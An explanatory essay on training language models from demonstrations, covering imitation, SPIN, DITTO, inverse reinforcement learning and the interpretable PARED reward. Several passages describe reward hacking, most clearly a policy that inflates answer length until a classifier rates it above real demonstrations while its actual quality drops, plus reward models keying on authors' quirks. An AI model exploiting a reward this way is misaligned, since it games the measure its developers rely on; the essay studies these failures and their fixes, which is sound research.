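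Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to get around a rug to reach a goal. If both routes in a comparison end at the goal, the person's choice may show that they want the robot to avoid the rug, but not that they care about the goal. A demonstrated route shows both, because the person could have gone somewhere else. Likewise, if two pieces of medical advice leave out a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, comparing them can't reveal that the warning matters, but a physician writing the advice will probably include it.

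The drawback of demonstrations is that the learner has to guess which options the person considered. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there is a fourth answer, D, that the person never thought of. A learner that assumes the person considered D will calculate that they would write A 61% of the time if D's reward is 0, but only 11% of the time if it is 4. When the person writes A, the learner will therefore treat this as 5.4 to 1 evidence that D's reward is 0 rather than 4, even though the person might have liked D best. Comparing A with D avoids this problem because the annotator sees both answers.

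### Imitation before comparisons

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train the model to imitate them, through supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the training set covered some 13,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors had to write their own for the first InstructGPT models, because customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions.

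After fine-tuning GPT-3 on the demonstrations, OpenAI continued with the usual RLHF steps, for which the contractors ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time over those of the largest model trained only on demonstrations, so the rankings added a good deal to what the model had learned by imitation. These contractors had also produced the training data, but a separate group who had produced none had similar preferences.

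The demonstrations also had a smaller use, which was to set the zero point for rewards. Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted them until the demonstrations' average reward was zero. An answer with a positive reward then scored higher than the average demonstration.

When a model learns by imitation, its errors can compound over a long answer. During fine-tuning, it learns to continue text that the demonstrator wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. After one odd word, it may be in the middle of a sentence unlike any it trained on. Suppose the model has a 0.001 chance of slipping at each word of a 100-word answer. We would expect 0.1 bad words if it always recovers at once, but about five if every word after the first slip is also bad. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work in which an imitator's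 errors can grow with the square of the length, as they do in this worst case.

The quality of the examples also matters. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) found that fine-tuning models on the winning answers from a set of preference labels gave almost no improvement, while fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers helped considerably. A winning answer only has to be better than the losing one, so it may not be worth imitating.

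### Ranking the demonstration above the model's answer

A developer who has demonstrations can create preference labels without asking anyone. The model answers the same prompt, and the developer records the demonstration as the winner. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind, called SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Like DPO, it trains the policy directly on each pair, with a loss of the form

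−log σ(a × (gain of the demonstration − gain of the model's answer))

where a is a constant and the gain is the increase in an answer's log-probability relative to a reference model. At the start both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. If a is 1 and training doubles the probability of the demonstration while halving that of the model's own answer, the difference is log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22. Ordinary fine-tuning would only raise the probability of the demonstration. SPIN then repeats the process with new answers from the updated model.

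Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a large set of conversations that ChatGPT wrote. Further fine-tuning on the same data either didn't help or made the model worse. But SPIN, using 50,000 of the conversations, raised the model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, from 58.1 to 63.2. This was about as good as a model trained on 62,000 additional preference labels. Chen and colleagues also prove that SPIN stops improving the model only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, so SPIN aims for the demonstrator's level and can't take the model beyond it.

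SPIN needs thousands of demonstrations, but one person who wants a model to write in their own style may be willing to provide only a few. For this case, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) developed DITTO in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. It uses fewer than ten demonstrations and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
2. Sample several answers to each demonstrated prompt.
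3. Rank the demonstrations above all the model's answers, and the answers of later versions of the model above those of earlier ones.
4. Train on pairs from this ranking with DPO, then return to step 2.

In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with the current model's answer, 20% compare one with an older answer, and 10% compare answers from two versions of the model. Seven demonstrations with ten samples each over four rounds provide 280 pairs that include a demonstration. All 280 depend on the same seven texts, so including older answers helps prevent overfitting.

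Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and articles by particular authors, using a 7-billion-parameter model. DITTO's average win rate was 11 points higher than fine-tuning's, 20 points higher than SPIN's and 33 points higher than that of a model with the examples in its prompt. They then asked 16 people to edit emails written by GPT-4 until they were satisfied, and used the edited emails as demonstrations. DITTO beat fine-tuning by 12 points and beat prompts the participants wrote to describe what they wanted by 28 points.

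Shaikh and colleagues also report that DITTO needed roughly a tenth as many examples as training on an individual's preference labels. But writing an email takes longer than choosing between two, so DITTO may not reduce the person's time by as much.

Both methods assume that the demonstration is better than anything the model writes. This is reasonable for personal style, since someone's own email will nearly always sound more like them than the model's. It is less reasonable for a maths problem that the model can solve more elegantly than the demonstrator, because recording the demonstration as the winner is then a labelling error.

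Shaikh and colleagues argue that DITTO can still outperform the demonstrator, and they give a condition that guarantees it. The condition compares the demonstrator's reward with that of an ideal policy and allows for how far the trained policy is from the ideal. But after substituting the known formula for the ideal policy, the condition reduces to the trained policy earning more reward than the demonstrator, so a developer can't use it to predict when this will happen. The derivation of DITTO also assumes that the demonstrator already maximises the reward, which would make outperforming the demonstrator impossible.

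### Inferring a reward

SPIN and DITTO produce a policy but no separate reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. In the version by Zeng and colleagues, the best reward function is the one whose trained policy would be most likely to write them. The method alternates between training the policy against the current reward and adjusting the reward in the direction

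average gradient of the reward on demonstrations − average gradient of the reward on the policy's answers

This raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers. Suppose the reward adds up a weight for each trait an answer has, and 90% of the demonstrations warn about a risk but only 40% of the policy's answers do. The gradient for the warning weight is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the weight rises. Training against the new reward makes the policy warn more often. Once 90% of its answers include a warning, the gradient is zero and the weight stops changing.

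In practice, Zeng and colleagues apply the usual Bradley–Terry loss to pairs, as if an annotator had preferred the demonstration to the policy's answer. They tested the method on UltraChat with another 7-billion-parameter model. These are the accuracies on RewardBench of the resulting reward model and of the rewards implied by the SPIN policies:

| Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
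|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 74.1% | 55.9% |
| SPIN, two rounds | 22.4% | 52.1% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 38.9% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, two rounds | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

The reward model improved on everything except safety, where it ended up no better than chance. This may be because UltraChat contains too few demonstrations of how to handle dangerous requests. Its average of 69.8% is also well below the 88.8% that NVIDIA reached with human ratings from HelpSteer2, although NVIDIA's model had ten times as many parameters.

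The policy's score on MT-Bench also rose, from 5.37 to 6.60. The SPIN policy reached 6.16 after one round and then fell to 3.29, although Chen and colleagues had reported steady improvement from round to round. The two groups started from different models, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using demonstrations from a model almost seven times as large. An AI judge preferred the small model's summaries to the demonstrator's 24% of the time after imitation and 33% of the time after inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstrator had been trained by RLHF on human preference labels, so the small model could have learned those preferences indirectly. The result therefore doesn't show that a developer can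 do without such labels altogether.

### When the reward model recognises the author

A reward model trained to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers can succeed without learning anything about quality. If people wrote the demonstrations, the reward model may learn to recognise human writing, and the policy then earns reward for imitating the writers' quirks.

Sun and van der Schaar get round this by leaving the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data. They first fine-tune a model on the demonstrations. They then train the reward model to prefer the fine-tuned model's answers to those it wrote before fine-tuning. Suppose the answers have these traits:

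| Trait | Demonstrations | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about the risk | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Has the author's subtle phrasing | 95% | 5% | 10% |

If the reward model learns to separate the demonstrations from the original model's answers, phrasing is a better clue than the warning, because it differs by 90 points and the warning by 50. The problem is worse if the fine-tuned model's answers replace the original ones, since phrasing then differs by 85 points and the warning by only 20. If the reward model instead learns to separate the original model's answers from the fine-tuned model's, it learns mostly about warnings, which differ by 30 points, while phrasing differs by only 5.

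This works for habits that are hard for the model to copy. A habit it can easily learn, such as opening every answer with a greeting, would still separate the two sets of answers and earn a reward.

Sun and van der Schaar compared this reward model with one trained on human preference labels. They used prompts from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness and took GPT-4's answers as the demonstrations. Each reward model picked the best of several answers from the same fine-tuned policy, which was GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. GPT-4 then judged which pick was better:

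| Task | Demonstration-based pick better | Tie | Preference-based pick better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The demonstration-based reward model did better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. Answers selected by either model beat the fine-tuned policy's ordinary answers on helpfulness more than 93% of the time.

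The comparison probably overstates the benefit of demonstrations. GPT-4 both wrote them and judged the results, so it may have favoured a reward model that had learned GPT-4's standards. The demonstration-based reward model was also trained on answers from the policy it was judging, while the preference labels covered answers from other models. The researchers didn't train a policy against either reward model, so it is unclear which would have been more reliable under stronger optimisation.

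### A reward with eight readable features

Another way to stop a reward model from recognising the author is to hide most of the text from it. PARED, which Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) present in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a language model, five are the shares of different topics in the text, and the last is the length. A simple classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the policy's answers using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is

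log(probability that the answer is a demonstration)

The classifier has only 44 weights and a constant, so a developer can read what it has learned. During training, PARED keeps refitting it to the policy's latest answers.

Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of the original model:

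| Training | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO with demonstrations as winners | 82.0% |
| Imitation, then the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% |

Training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made the policy worse than imitation alone, while PARED used the same scores and improved it. This suggests that the demonstrations taught the classifier something useful about how to weigh the scores. But with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, simply averaging the scores did much better, at 75.9% against 61.8% for PARED. PARED's advantage on Qwen may therefore not carry over to other models.

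Wiliński and colleagues didn't compare PARED with a reward model trained on human preference labels, so their results don't show whether it is a good substitute for one. PARED also still relies indirectly on human preferences, because its two quality scores come from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma chatbot, which its developer presumably trained using preference data.

When the researchers stopped refitting the classifier, the policy's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. The researchers could see why from the classifier's readable weights. In the classifier for children, this growth multiplied the classifier's odds that an answer was a demonstration by almost eight through the length terms alone. By the end, the classifier ranked the policy's answers above real demonstrations about 92% of the time, but the policy's win rate over the original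 model was only 58.1%.

Repeatedly refitting the classifier on the policy's latest answers kept their length near 648 tokens and gave a win rate of 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% without refitting. A developer who can see which feature the policy is exploiting can therefore fix the reward by hand. With a large neural reward model, the developer would notice the long answers but would find it harder to identify the cause.

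Wiliński and colleagues describe related work by Damani and colleagues (2026), who trained a classifier to recognise human-like stories. A classifier given the whole story used length as a shortcut and made training unstable, while training was more stable with one given a summary of the story's features.

Like the attribute-based reward models that Collins and colleagues trained on images, PARED can't reward a quality that isn't on its list, such as humour.

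### Asking for comparisons afterwards

A demonstration shows which answer someone wants most, but reveals less about which mistakes are worst. Suppose the learner is sure that answer A is worth 2, and thinks it equally likely that B and C are worth 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. If the person chooses each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its worth, they would write A with a probability of 67% in either case, so seeing them write A doesn't help the learner rank B and C. If the person instead compares B and C and prefers B, the odds that B is worth more become 2.7 to 1. A policy needs this ranking because it won't always manage to write A.

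If the two kinds of evidence are independent, we can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios. For example, if someone writes A and then prefers A to B, the combined evidence favours rewards of 2, 1 and 0 over 0, 1 and 2 by 7.4 × 2.7, or 20 to 1. But the two may not be independent, because people are likely to prefer an answer they have just written.

Jeon and colleagues simulated the choice between demonstrations and comparisons on grids of coloured squares. A hidden reward depended on the colours along a route, and the learner had ten queries to infer it. Demonstrations ruled out most of the possible rewards within a few queries and then stopped helping much, because the same routes were best under all the remaining candidates. Comparisons were slower but could separate these candidates. A learner that could use both chose demonstrations first and comparisons later. It ended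 up closer to the true reward than a learner using only demonstrations, and took fewer queries than one using only comparisons.

The experiment used simulated people who never made mistakes, and it counted a demonstration as no more effort than a comparison. If a demonstration took ten times as long, the learner might do better to ask for comparisons sooner. Jeon and colleagues note that the calculation can easily include differences in time and effort, but their experiment did not include them.

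Researchers had already used the same order in practice. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained reward models for Atari games on human demonstrations and then refined them with comparisons between short clips of play. The resulting agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Bıyık and colleagues (2022) did much the same with robots. They used demonstrations to form a first estimate of the reward and then chose the comparisons that would narrow it down most, favouring those that a person would find easy to answer. InstructGPT's training also followed this order, but the demonstrations trained the policy and only the comparisons trained the reward model.

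### Editing an answer instead of writing one

Correcting a model's answer usually takes less work than writing one from scratch. It also makes the author harder to recognise, because the two versions share most of their words. The remaining differences are more likely to be things the editor cared about.

Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a correction. The more cautious one treats it as a comparison, in which the edited version is better than the original. The second treats it as a choice from all the changes the editor could have made. The second interpretation provides more information but assumes that the editor was happy with everything they left alone.

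Suppose a physician editing a draft answer corrects a dangerous dose but doesn't notice that the answer fails to mention a drug interaction. Under the first interpretation, the learner infers only that the new dose is better. Under the second, it also infers that the physician considered adding a warning and decided against it. A model trained to imitate the edited answer would copy the omission too. Starting from a draft can also make the demonstration worse, because someone writing from scratch might have remembered the warning.

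The emails in the DITTO study were edits of this kind, and DITTO treated them as full demonstrations. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 contains edits on a much larger scale, along with people's written feedback on answers and the preference labels described earlier. NVIDIA used this material to train one model to give feedback and another to revise an answer in response. The edits therefore improve answers directly, whereas the usual RLHF pipeline would first use them to train a reward model. In CH-Wang and colleagues' work, by contrast, people only marked the faulty passages and a model did the rewriting.

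### Cost and imperfect demonstrators

Ranking nine answers to a prompt, as InstructGPT's contractors sometimes did, produces 36 comparisons, while writing an answer produces one demonstration. This helps explain why developers who pay for both usually collect many more comparisons than demonstrations.

Sun and van der Schaar point out that demonstrations often exist already. A hospital has records of its doctors' diagnoses and prescriptions, and a company has transcripts from its best support staff. An organisation can train on this material privately, without sending it to annotators. However, these records show what people did with the time and information they had, which may not be what they would want an assistant to do.

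Demonstrators also differ in skill, which b represents in the choice formula. Suppose someone wants the rewards 2, 1 and 0 but writes carelessly, with b = 0.5. They will write A 51% of the time, B 31% and C 19%. A learner that wrongly assumes b = 2 treats each C as 55-to-1 evidence for the reverse rewards of 0, 1 and 2, when the correct ratio is 2.7 to 1. With many demonstrations, the more frequent As will outweigh the Cs. But with only a handful, as in DITTO, one bad example could seriously mislead the learner.

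Collecting more examples doesn't correct mistakes that demonstrators make consistently, just as it doesn't correct a bias that annotators share. If the demonstrators always forget a certain warning and the policy sometimes includes it, inverse reinforcement learning will give the warning a negative weight.

It is also unclear how well these methods work with demonstrations written by people. In all the experiments above that trained an explicit reward for a language model, the demonstrations came from another model, usually one much stronger than the policy. A model's answers are easy to collect in large numbers and consistent in style. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that expert demonstrations by people may be scarce. Demonstrations by human experts would also vary more in style and quality. DITTO used people's own writing, but to learn their personal style, where their skill matters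 less.

Ranking demonstrations can help when the demonstrators are imperfect. Shaikh and colleagues credit Brown and colleagues (2019) with first showing that ranked demonstrations could produce a policy better than the demonstrator. If each of a writer's three drafts is better than the last, a reward model can learn what improved each time and reward answers that go further in the same direction. A later version of the method removed the need for people to rank demonstrations by adding random errors to the demonstrator's behaviour and assuming that more errors made it worse.

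The method can fail if something besides quality also changes from draft to draft. If each draft is longer than the last, the reward model may learn that longer answers are better, and the policy will then produce answers much longer than the writer would have written.
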